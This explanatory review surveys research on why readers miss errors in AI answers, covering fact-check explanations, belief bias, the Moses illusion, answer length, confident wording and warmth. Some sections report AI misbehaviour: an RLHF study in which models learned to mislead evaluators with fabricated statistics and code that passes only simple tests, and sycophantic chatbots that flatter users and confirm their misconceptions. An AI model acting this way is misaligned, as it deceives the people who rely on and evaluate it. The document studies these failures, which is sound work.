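When the explanation was wrong, participants did worse than people who had seen only the claim and were more or less guessing. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect how badly they did in those cases, since it was about the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%). Explanations cut the time per claim from two and a half minutes to about one. Participants don't seem to have slowed down when an explanation was wrong, as they spent about as long on those claims as on the others.

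Si and colleagues asked participants how they had decided. Those who had accepted a wrong explanation often said that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the subject.

The 35% figure is imprecise because each group made only about 70 judgments of claims that ChatGPT got wrong. It may also reflect errors other than bad reasoning. Si and colleagues sorted the explanations by whether their verdicts were correct, not by the quality of their reasoning, and a wrong verdict could also come from an invented detail or a misread passage.

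The study dates from the summer of 2023, but later experiments with other material have also found that AI fact-checks can mislead people. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), people judged political headlines. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* that the AI was good at identifying false headlines, but its checks did not reliably help people tell true headlines from false ones.

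*On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* also found that wrong AI labels misled crowd workers. But these workers were less confident in the mistakes they made by relying on the AI. Shaw and Nave found no such drop in confidence when the AI's advice was wrong. Perhaps people feel less sure about the truth of a public statement than about a puzzle with a neat numerical answer, though nobody has compared the two directly.

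### Arguments from a model trained on human approval

AI companies train assistants partly on people's judgments of the assistants' answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people approve of convincing mistakes, this training could make an assistant's mistakes more convincing.

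Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks, then asked people to evaluate answers from before and after the training without telling them which was which. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who had three minutes per question. In the second, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and they could run it. All evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

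| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. The reading results are especially informative because they cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had only one wrong option, so the model gave the same wrong answer both times and only its argument changed.

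One question was about redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions of the model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would end up with more money. Before training, the model argued that publishers would no longer need to charge readers, so they could spend the money they would have made from subscriptions. But publishers wouldn't have that money if they stopped selling subscriptions.

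After training, the model instead quoted statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. Even if the figures were real, they would be about whole economies and would not show that publishers gained anything. One evaluator objected to neither the fabrication nor the flawed reasoning, and agreed because of the "statement and statistics".

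The experiment is now disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and encouraged the model to exploit flaws in its scoring. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on an earlier post about the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, writes that Wen defends the setup as realistic. In another version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues accept that training for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead.

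Their objection is mainly about how the model came to write more convincing arguments. Evaluators still accepted the same wrong answers more often when the arguments for them were different, so we can learn something about readers from the experiment, even if it is poor evidence about what ordinary training does to AI models.

### Why contradictions are easier to catch

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who correctly rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself (40.7% of only about 25 judgments). For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx, New York. A participant commented, "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim."

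Wen and colleagues noticed that, before training, their model often contradicted itself when it defended a wrong answer. In one case it began by arguing for one option and finished by arguing for the other, which evaluators caught easily. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and some contained subtle mistakes about cause and effect that evaluators missed. These observations come from reading examples and evaluators' comments, not from a count, but they fit with the results of Park and colleagues, whose participants caught 69% of contradictions.

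An invalid step takes more work to notice than a contradiction, because both halves of a contradiction are on the page. A step is invalid if the statements before it could all be true while the conclusion is false, so the reader has to think of a situation, which the answer doesn't mention, where that happens. For the midnight claim about paracetamol, the reader has to think of someone who takes tablets late in the evening and again soon after midnight.

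Readers can catch the invalid step in the wrong explanation of the bat-and-ball problem by working out the price of the bat, which the explanation never mentions. The total then comes to $1.20, which contradicts the $1.10 in the first sentence. Readers who don't do this see no conflict in the explanation.

Many people probably see the lack of any obvious conflict as a sign that an answer is right. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers often confused correctness with other qualities, such as consistency and relevance. People are also less critical of a bad argument when they already believe its conclusion, a tendency known as belief bias.

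### When does it help to see the reasoning?

Seeing the reasoning helps when it exposes the mistake. If ChatGPT had only labeled the claim about Hughes false, the participant would have had no sign that the answer was wrong. An explanation that placed his burial in Boston would have done harm, because it would have matched the wrong verdict.

Whether explanations help on average depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people with an explanation did 8 percentage points better than people with Wikipedia passages when ChatGPT was right (87% against 79%) and 19 points worse when it was wrong (35% against 54%). If *p* is the share of claims that the AI gets right, explanations come out ahead when

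8*p* > 19(1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 70%. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same figures would give readers an overall accuracy of 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. They would still accept 65% of the wrong verdicts. This assumes that people would treat a better AI's explanations the way they treated GPT-3.5's, and they might well trust them more.

When ChatGPT's single explanation was wrong, showing participants an argument for each side instead raised their accuracy from 35% to 56%. But when the single explanation was right, showing both arguments lowered accuracy from 87% to 73%. Given how often ChatGPT was right, that works out to about 69% overall, which is lower than with one explanation. Participants mostly chose the side that seemed more convincing, and ChatGPT's argument for the wrong side could be convincing. For example, to support a false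 claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it ranked him third in all-time wins instead of fifth.

These studies don't show how much of the harm comes from the reasoning itself. Si and colleagues had no group that saw only ChatGPT's verdict, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot always explained its answer. People might have followed the same verdicts and answers just as often without an explanation. The reading task by Wen and colleagues comes closest to measuring the effect of the reasoning, because the wrong option stayed the same and only the argument changed.

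Readers who check the reasoning also need to choose a test that a wrong answer would fail. The students in the programming task usually ran a few simple tests. Before training, the model's faulty programs typically failed the first one. After training, which rewarded programs for passing simple tests, some faulty programs passed every test that a student tried. In one case, the later program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier one, but its faults were harder to catch. The students made the same mistake as someone who checks that $1.00 and $0.10 add up to $1.10 but doesn't check the difference between them.

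## Why do errors that fit the reader's expectations get past?

Readers tend to check what surprises them. Some people in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said they verify an AI answer only when it seems wrong, and an error that matches what a reader expects won't seem wrong. Such an error may be a false detail that closely resembles the true one, a bad argument for something the reader already believes, or a repetition of a mistake the reader has just made. Psychologists were studying the first two kinds decades before chatbots existed. Experiments on agreement between readers and AI are recent, and most of them measure reliance.

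### Wrong names that are nearly right

In the Moses illusion, most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

Erickson and Mattson demonstrated this in 1981. In their first experiment, people read four questions that each contained a wrong name, one sentence at a time on a computer, and answered as if nothing were wrong 52% of the time. They also checked whether people knew the right names, and ignorance didn't explain the result.

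Some participants may have noticed the wrong name and politely answered the question they thought the researchers meant. A second experiment suggests that politeness isn't the whole explanation. Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements and had people read them in a booklet and judge whether they were true. Someone who spots the wrong name has no polite reason to call the statement true, but people still let 26.5% of the errors pass. That is about half the earlier rate, though the booklet may also have given them more time to read.

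A wrong name gets past readers only if it resembles the right one. *The Moses illusion* points out that Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water. If the question names Nixon instead, people notice the error. A shared surname can also be enough. According to *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, people usually accept a question about what Louis Armstrong said when he first stepped onto the moon, even though they know he was a jazz musician.

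Here are three wrong versions of one fact, made up for illustration. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928.

| Wrong sentence | What the wrong name shares with the right one |
|---|---|
| "Louis Pasteur discovered penicillin in 1928." | Both men were famous for their work on microbes |
| "Ian Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928." | The surname |
| "Richard Nixon discovered penicillin in 1928." | Nothing relevant |

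The best-supported explanation, according to *The Moses illusion*, is that people detect such errors in two passes. They first compare the sentence roughly with what they know, then inspect it closely only if something doesn't seem to match. Nixon fails the rough comparison, but Pasteur may pass it, and then the reader skips the closer inspection that would have revealed the mistake.

Iwamoto and colleagues found that AI models tend to make mistakes like the Pasteur one, so readers may miss them even when they know the right name.

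People seem to miss more errors when the text is easy to read. In two experiments described in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people caught more of the wrong names when the questions were in a hard-to-read font. But they also gave fewer correct answers to a question that contained no error. The font apparently made them less willing to trust the first answer that came to mind, whether it was right or wrong. AI answers are usually very easy to read, so we might expect people to miss more errors in them, but these experiments didn't test that.

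### Bad arguments for believable conclusions

The classic demonstration of belief bias, people's leniency toward arguments for conclusions they already believe, comes from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. One of the arguments in the study went roughly like this:

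> Nothing addictive is cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, since people can be addicted to alcohol, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things and cheap cigarettes also existed, both premises would be true but the conclusion would be false, because every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

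The reverse conclusion, that some cigarettes are not addictive, does follow from the same premises. If nothing addictive is cheap, the cheap cigarettes can't be addictive. Most people don't believe this conclusion, though.

Evans and colleagues put arguments like these in short passages written like newspaper articles. They told students to assume that everything in the passage was true and asked whether the conclusion followed. They ran three experiments, with 24, 64 and 32 students. The table shows how often the students accepted each kind of argument.

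| Argument | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions twice as often as valid arguments for unbelievable ones. In the later experiments, they accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions less often, but still two-thirds of the time. The instructions in the third experiment stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage, so confusion about the task is unlikely to explain the results.

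If rejecting an argument counts as flagging it, these figures give a d′ for believable conclusions of 0 in the first experiment and about 0.7 and 0.9 in the other two. For unbelievable conclusions, d′ was between 1.3 and 1.6. So students judged the logic better when they doubted the conclusion.

Park's participants showed no such improvement when they read an unpopular verdict, possibly because the tasks differed. Evans's students judged only whether a conclusion followed, while Park's participants could object to anything they considered an error, including the verdict itself. The d′ values in both studies are also rough.

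Psychologists still disagree about what causes belief bias. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first and examine the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The other is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. For example, the premises about cigarettes neither prove nor rule out that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Someone who thinks a conclusion only has to be consistent with the premises may accept this one because it is believable.

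Evans and colleagues found evidence that selective scrutiny, which resembles the habit of checking only AI answers that seem wrong, can't be the full explanation. They recorded some of the students thinking aloud. The share who worked forward from the premises to the conclusion was 26% for both believable and unbelievable conclusions. Even these students accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 73% among students who mentioned only the conclusion.

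*Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* offers another explanation, based on how long people look at the parts of an argument. It proposes that people process logic and belief in parallel, notice when the two conflict, and then need time to resolve the conflict.

To catch flawed reasoning in an AI answer, a reader has to look for a counterexample as well as read the steps. About half of the students who started from the premises were misled even though they had read them, so selective scrutiny can't be the whole problem. People have little reason to look for a counterexample when the conclusion already seems right. The false claim that a daily limit on paracetamol starts again at midnight also seems right, because other daily limits, such as those on bank cards, often do work that way.

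### When the AI agrees with the reader

An AI answer can also match a judgment the reader has already made. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such a match. They gave 81 people, most of them under 35, eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, participants chose the most likely of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A computer voice then recommended a diagnosis and gave a short reason, and participants chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

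The recommendations came from a script. For half the descriptions, the voice confirmed whatever the participant had chosen, and for the other half it recommended something else.

| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to the final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Participants almost never reconsidered a choice that the AI had confirmed, and they became much surer of it. The results were nearly the same with a humanlike voice as with a machinelike one.

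The extra time after a disagreement doesn't prove that people examined the recommendation more carefully, since they also had a new choice to make. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that agreement raised confidence a lot while disagreement barely lowered it, and they take this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports one's beliefs. But the average change after disagreement, −0.09, combines two groups. Participants who kept their diagnosis became less confident, by 0.36 points, while those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Someone who adopts an adviser's answer because they trust the adviser has no reason to become less confident.

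The experiment measured reliance but couldn't measure error detection, because the researchers didn't score the diagnoses as correct or incorrect. The symptoms came from an artificial dataset, and no doctor had checked the cases.

An earlier experiment with experts did involve known errors. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues asked pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumor cells, first alone and then with an AI's help. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, a team that also includes Rosbach, report that when the AI repeated a pathologist's wrong estimate, it reinforced the mistake. Rosbach's team calls this "false confirmation". Time pressure weakened the effect, which is surprising if people simply stop checking when they're rushed.

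*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an online experiment that recorded 304 people's beliefs before and after they read an AI answer. The changes in belief depended on how strongly participants had held the belief beforehand and on whether they thought the AI agreed with them.

None of these experiments asked people to find an error in an answer they agreed with. The closest evidence is still Park's study, in which people who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report a flaw in the reasoning.

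### Isn't it reasonable to trust agreement?

Believing an answer because it fits what you know is often sensible, since people can't check everything and most of what they believe about familiar subjects is true. The students who accepted the bad argument about addiction still ended up with a true belief, and the faulty logic would have hurt them only if they had reused it elsewhere.

Agreement between two sources is also evidence that their answer is right. In an invented example, a reader answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. An AI answers the same questions without seeing the reader's answers, and gets 90% right both where the reader was right and where the reader was wrong. Both are then right on 54 questions (60 × 0.9) and both wrong on 4 (40 × 0.1). They agree on 58 questions and are right on 93% of those, so checking only the other 42 is a good use of the reader's time.

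The calculation works only if the AI reaches its answers independently. If it instead sees the reader's answer and switches to it on half of the questions where they would have disagreed, the two agree on 21 more questions. On 3 of these the AI replaces a wrong answer with the reader's right one, and on 18 it replaces a right answer with the reader's wrong one.

| How the AI behaves | Questions on which they agree | Share of the agreed answers that are right |
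|---|---|---|
| Answers independently | 58 | 93% |
| Gives in half the time | 79 | 72% |
| Always gives in | 100 | 60% |

In the last row, agreement adds no information, because the reader was already right 60% of the time. The reader still trusts agreement, and an answer that agrees looks the same in all three cases. In the second row, the reader would accept 22 wrong answers without checking, compared with 4 when the AI answered independently.

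A reader and an AI can also make the same mistake when the AI's answer isn't tailored to please the reader, because a popular misconception may be common both among readers and in the AI's training text. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments, for example, would have confirmed many participants' wrong first guesses.

### A chatbot that goes along with the user's mistakes

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with its user. It makes errors especially hard to catch because it puts them where the user is least likely to look. If someone includes a false claim in a question, a sycophantic assistant builds its answer on that claim, which the user already believes.

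Training a model on users' approval can encourage it to agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model for many users, because it flattered and agreed with people too much. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025, *Invisible Saboteurs*).

Bo and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects people who are still learning a subject. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning and gave each two faulty programs to repair. Each program trained a model to sort cases into two groups, such as people with high and low incomes, and contained four planted errors. The students used a different chatbot for each program, and the team varied the order and which chatbot went with which program.

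Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either one replied, another copy of the model looked for misconceptions in the student's message and passed them to the chatbot. The high-sycophancy chatbot had instructions to support those misconceptions, while the low-sycophancy chatbot had no such instructions and usually corrected them.

For example, the income model was overfitting, meaning it had learned its training examples so closely that it did badly on new ones. A student might wrongly diagnose underfitting, where a model is too simple to learn the pattern, and ask how to fix it. A sycophantic chatbot would praise the idea and suggest ways to make the model more complex, which would make the overfitting worse. The code might be good code for fixing underfitting, so a student who inspected it could find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the student's own diagnosis.

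The students wrote down their own ideas about each program and rated how sure they were that 12 statements about it were true or false. They then worked with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes and rated the statements again.

| | High-sycophancy chatbot | Low-sycophancy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent over-relying on unhelpful advice | 47.4% | 3% |
| Beliefs that were wrong at the start | No significant change | Moved toward the truth |
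| Average share of the possible improvement achieved | 4.8% | 49.3% |

The gap between 47.4% and 3% partly reflects how the team defined over-reliance, which required a misconceived question, a reply that confirmed the misconception, and a student who acted on the reply. A chatbot that usually corrects misconceptions gives students few chances to over-rely. The sycophantic chatbot gave worse advice, but it doesn't seem to have made students more trusting. They asked both chatbots misconceived questions about equally often and relied on both to a similar degree.

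In Bo and colleagues' quiz results, students' misconceptions didn't significantly improve with the sycophantic chatbot. This is weaker than their claim that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, because the chatbot may have left those beliefs roughly unchanged. The total number of correct beliefs rose slightly with both chatbots, with no significant difference between them.

Afterward, the team asked the students whether they had noticed any differences between the chatbots.

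| What students said | Students |
|---|---|
| Described a difference related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness | 7 (29%) |
| Noticed a difference but put it down to something else, such as formatting | 5 (21%) |
| Noticed no difference | 12 (50%) |

Bo and colleagues combine the last two rows and report that 71% failed to detect the sycophancy. The students' ratings of the chatbots' helpfulness and reliability also did not differ significantly. They did notice some differences, since they rated the low-sycophancy chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and thought they had improved the program more with it. But some students blamed themselves for the other chatbot's shortcomings. One thought they had done worse with it because they had asked uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any.

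This is a very small study of students at one university, and its setup probably exaggerated the effect. The team encouraged students to begin with their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with, and the extra step of listing misconceptions made the other chatbot more corrective than an ordinary assistant. Performance scores also varied greatly between students. On the other hand, about 15 minutes is a short time to get to know a chatbot, and more students might have noticed the difference with longer use of both.

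The questions about the chatbots also measured whether students noticed a pattern of behavior, and someone can notice that a chatbot is too agreeable without knowing which of its answers are wrong. Many students said that when they used chatbots in everyday life, they had seen them agree with everything. One student said that wrong information is easy to spot in a field you know well, but that they couldn't really tell in this task.

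Correcting the user doesn't always work either. One student told the low-sycophancy chatbot that the income model probably wasn't overfitting, because it used only six features. The chatbot correctly said that it was overfitting. The student kept the original belief and later rated the chatbot low on reliability because it had disagreed.

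## Do length, position and confident wording hide errors?

People who check only the claims that seem wrong will miss errors that fit their expectations. Checking claims at random avoids this, but a few random checks find few of the errors in a long answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. No well-known experiment seems to have tested whether errors are easier to miss near the end of an answer.

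### What a few checks can find

If a reader checks *k* of an answer's *n* separate claims, chosen at random, the chance that a given error is among them is *k*/*n*. With 40 claims and four checks, that is 10%.

If the answer contains two errors, the reader misses both when both are among the 36 unchecked claims. The chance that the first error is there is 36/40. If it is, 35 of the other 39 claims are also unchecked, so the chance for the second error is 35/39:

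36/40 × 35/39 ≈ 0.81

The reader therefore misses both errors about 81% of the time, and finds both less than 1% of the time (4/40 × 3/39). The reader would have to check 12 claims to find at least one error more often than not, and 38 of the 40 to find both at least 90% of the time. These figures are optimistic because they assume that checking a false claim always reveals the error.

Now suppose the answer gets longer while errors stay equally common, at one in every 20 claims, and the reader still makes four checks.

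| Claims | Errors | Chance of missing every error | Average number of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 40 | 2 | 81% | 1.8 |
| 80 | 4 | 81% | 3.8 |

The reader is about as likely to find no errors in the longest answer as in the shortest, but misses nearly five times as many in the longest.

Readers may also concentrate on the opening. If three of the four checks go to the first ten claims and one goes to the other 30, an error in the opening has a 30% chance of being checked, and a later error has about a 3% chance.

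| Where the two errors are | Misses both, checking at random | Misses both, checking mostly the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the first ten claims | 81% | 47% |
| One in the first ten, one later | 81% | 68% |
| Both later | 81% | 93% |

If errors are equally likely anywhere in the answer, a reader who favors the opening when checking misses both errors about 81% of the time, the same as a reader who checks at random. This habit does harm only when errors tend to come later. It can even be sensible if the opening contains the claim the reader will act on, such as the maximum dose of a medicine.

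### Errors near the end

People seem to look more at the beginning of an AI answer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to estimate where 59 crowd workers were looking as they read. The workers chose subjects they wanted to know more about, asked an AI model at least three questions on each, and rated the answers.

On average, people paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. They quickly reached the end of short answers and then went back over them. With longer answers, they moved through the text more slowly and spent more of their time on the early part. But individuals differed a great deal. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer at all.

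Ordinary users may read even less, because the workers knew that a webcam was recording them and had to spend at least 90 seconds on each subject. The team also removed some participants who had read little and written poor summaries. When two answers appeared side by side, people looked most at the opening words of the right-hand answer but at the upper middle of the left-hand one.

The study didn't measure whether anyone noticed an error, and people can look at a sentence without checking it. They might spend longer on the opening just because they are working out what the answer is about.

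Proofreading experiments measure how well people detect errors, and at least one found that position made little difference. In *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, Ahr (1959) had 216 students look for typing errors in 15 pages from a book about Canada. He placed the errors at random.

| Typing error | Found on pages 1–5 | Found on pages 6–10 | Found on pages 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
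| Missing letter, such as "yor" for "your" | 76% | 74% | 72% |
| Swapped letters, such as "tiem" for "time" | 82% | 78% | 81% |
| Wrong letter, such as "wark" for "work" | 89% | 89% | 87% |

The students were still finding about four-fifths of the errors at the end of fifteen pages, which is much longer than most AI answers. But they had instructions to go through every page, while a chatbot user can stop reading once they have what they need.

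Typing errors are also a poor substitute for false statements, because a reader can spot "wark" without following the sentence it is in. According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, people find spelling mistakes more easily than errors of meaning, which they can only find by connecting several words or sentences. Noise makes errors of meaning harder to find but doesn't affect the detection of spelling mistakes. Tiredness might have a similar effect. If so, readers' ability to spot false statements would decline more near the end of a long text than their ability to spot Ahr's typing errors did.

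The claim that people more often miss errors deep in an AI answer is therefore an inference from where people look and the likelihood that some of them stop reading. To test it, researchers would have to vary only the error's position. For example, they could put the false maximum of twelve paracetamol tablets in the first, middle or last paragraph of a long answer and show each version to a different group. None of the studies described so far did this, though such an experiment may already exist.

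### When errors are rare

Readers who rarely come across errors may stop looking for them. Psychologists have found something similar in visual search, where people look for an object in a cluttered picture. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for tools among overlapping photographs and showed that people are surprisingly bad at finding objects that rarely appear.

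Many experiments have since confirmed this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, reports that making targets rarer can raise the share people miss from 10% to 30–40% or more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a more extreme case, a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners too.

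Caruso's team combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people needed more evidence before saying they had found one. In signal detection terms, their criterion changed but their sensitivity, d′, did not change reliably. The smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true effect may be weaker than the average. In a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attributed most misses to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

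Reading an AI answer differs from these tasks in ways that could make the effect weaker or stronger. The searchers knew what they were looking for, while a reader doesn't know what form an error will take and usually isn't looking for one. Many of the searchers also learned after each picture whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback made the effect larger, presumably because it kept reminding people that targets were rare. In some other tasks, such as judging whether two photographs show the same face, the effect appeared only with feedback. Readers of AI answers seldom find out right away whether a claim was true.

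Ahr's experiment is a closer comparison because it involved reading. He gave each of six groups a different number of errors to find.

| Errors per five pages | Found on pages 1–10 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 71% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 15 | 78% |
| 30 | 86% |
| 60 | 85% |
| 120 | 79% |

Students whose texts had the fewest errors found the smallest share of them. But they didn't mark fewer correct words by mistake, so unlike the people in the visual searches, they weren't just more reluctant to mark things.

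Ahr then changed the number of errors for the last five pages, and the pattern mostly disappeared. Students found about 75% of the errors when there were six, 74% when there were 30 and 80% when there were 120, differences that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the rarity of errors affects how well readers find them.

If people catch fewer errors when errors are rare, experiments with many planted errors will overstate how often people catch them in everyday use. Two-thirds of the answers that Nahar's participants rated were hallucinated, far more than you would expect from a current assistant. But nobody told the participants which answers were wrong, so they may not have realized how common the errors were.

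Better AI models could also make their users less watchful. In an invented example, an old model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and its users catch 70% of the errors, so they miss six. A new model gets two wrong, but its users are less careful and catch 40%, so they miss 1.2 on average. The new model's users are still much better off, even though each error is twice as likely to get past them.

### Longer explanations

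In the experiment on length by Steyvers and colleagues, 179 people in the United States each saw an AI model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants had multiple-choice questions, on subjects ranging from high school to professional level, and others had trivia questions. The team deliberately included questions that were difficult for the models, so between 37% and 50% of the answers in the question sets were wrong.

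Every question came in versions of three lengths, and each participant saw only one version of a question.

| Version | Median length |
|---|---|
| Long explanation | 64–115 words, depending on the model |
| Short explanation | 24–34 words |
| No explanation, only the answer and how sure the model was | 9 words |

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. The evidence for a difference between short and long explanations was strong, with a Bayes factor of 25. This means the results were 25 times as likely if the two had different effects on confidence than if they had the same effect.

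Long explanations didn't help people recognize wrong answers. Given one correct and one wrong answer chosen at random, a participant would be more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance.

For each answer, the team also recorded the probability the model gave to being right. In the same comparison, these probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75–78% of the time, but the explanations conveyed little of this information to readers.

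Most participants probably knew too little to benefit from a longer explanation, even though it gives a reader more chances to notice something odd. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also had to answer the questions themselves, and they usually chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The "long" explanations in the experiment were only a few sentences, and some were no longer than the 65-word correct paracetamol answer near the beginning. The experiment compared them with one sentence or no explanation, so we can't assume that confidence would keep rising over several pages.

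The study also measured whether people judged the final answer correctly, not whether they noticed a mistake in the explanation. One question asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. The model correctly chose velocity, but one of its short explanations said that "velocity is a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions". This is false, because collisions conserve momentum, not velocity. A participant who spotted the mistake and lowered their estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct would have done worse on this measure than one who believed the explanation.

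People also seem to like longer answers. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), an eye-tracking study with 24 participants, the preferred responses were significantly longer than the rejected ones. If AI companies train assistants on preferences like these, the assistants may learn to write more than users will check.

### How sure the answer sounds

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording, beginning answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose with each step, and the evidence for this was even stronger than for length. The wording did not indicate whether an answer was right, because the team had the models write all three versions for every question. Confident wording also made Park's participants less likely to report an error.

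Confident wording hides errors when an assistant sounds equally sure of everything, but wording that reflects real uncertainty can expose them. The team reanalyzed only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's own probability, so that "I am not sure" came with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, though, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell anyone what the right one is.

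### Chatty and warm chatbots

A chatbot can also seem trustworthy because it is pleasant to talk to. A Penn State University news article, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it a question from a prepared list and got an answer containing false information.

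In one experiment, people who got a more conversational answer found the information more credible, even when it was absurd. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

McVerry doesn't report how large the effect was. Liao and Sundar measured credibility, so the result doesn't show how many people noticed the information was false. The assistant gave everyone false information, so we can't tell whether the conversational style made people worse at telling true from false or just more trusting of whatever it said.

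In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) also included correct answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot suggested the right answer to half the questions and a wrong one to the other half. Some participants, chosen at random, got a warm version of the chatbot, which gave the same information as the neutral version but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the subject further. Everyone could search the web or use other chatbots.

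When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high for people who had the warm version. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But when the chatbot was right, the estimated odds were also 1.9 times as high with the warm version, though this effect narrowly missed statistical significance. This looks more like a general tendency to agree with a friendly chatbot than a failure to notice its errors. Even that tendency is uncertain, because the effect of warmth was not significant when the team analyzed all the answers together.

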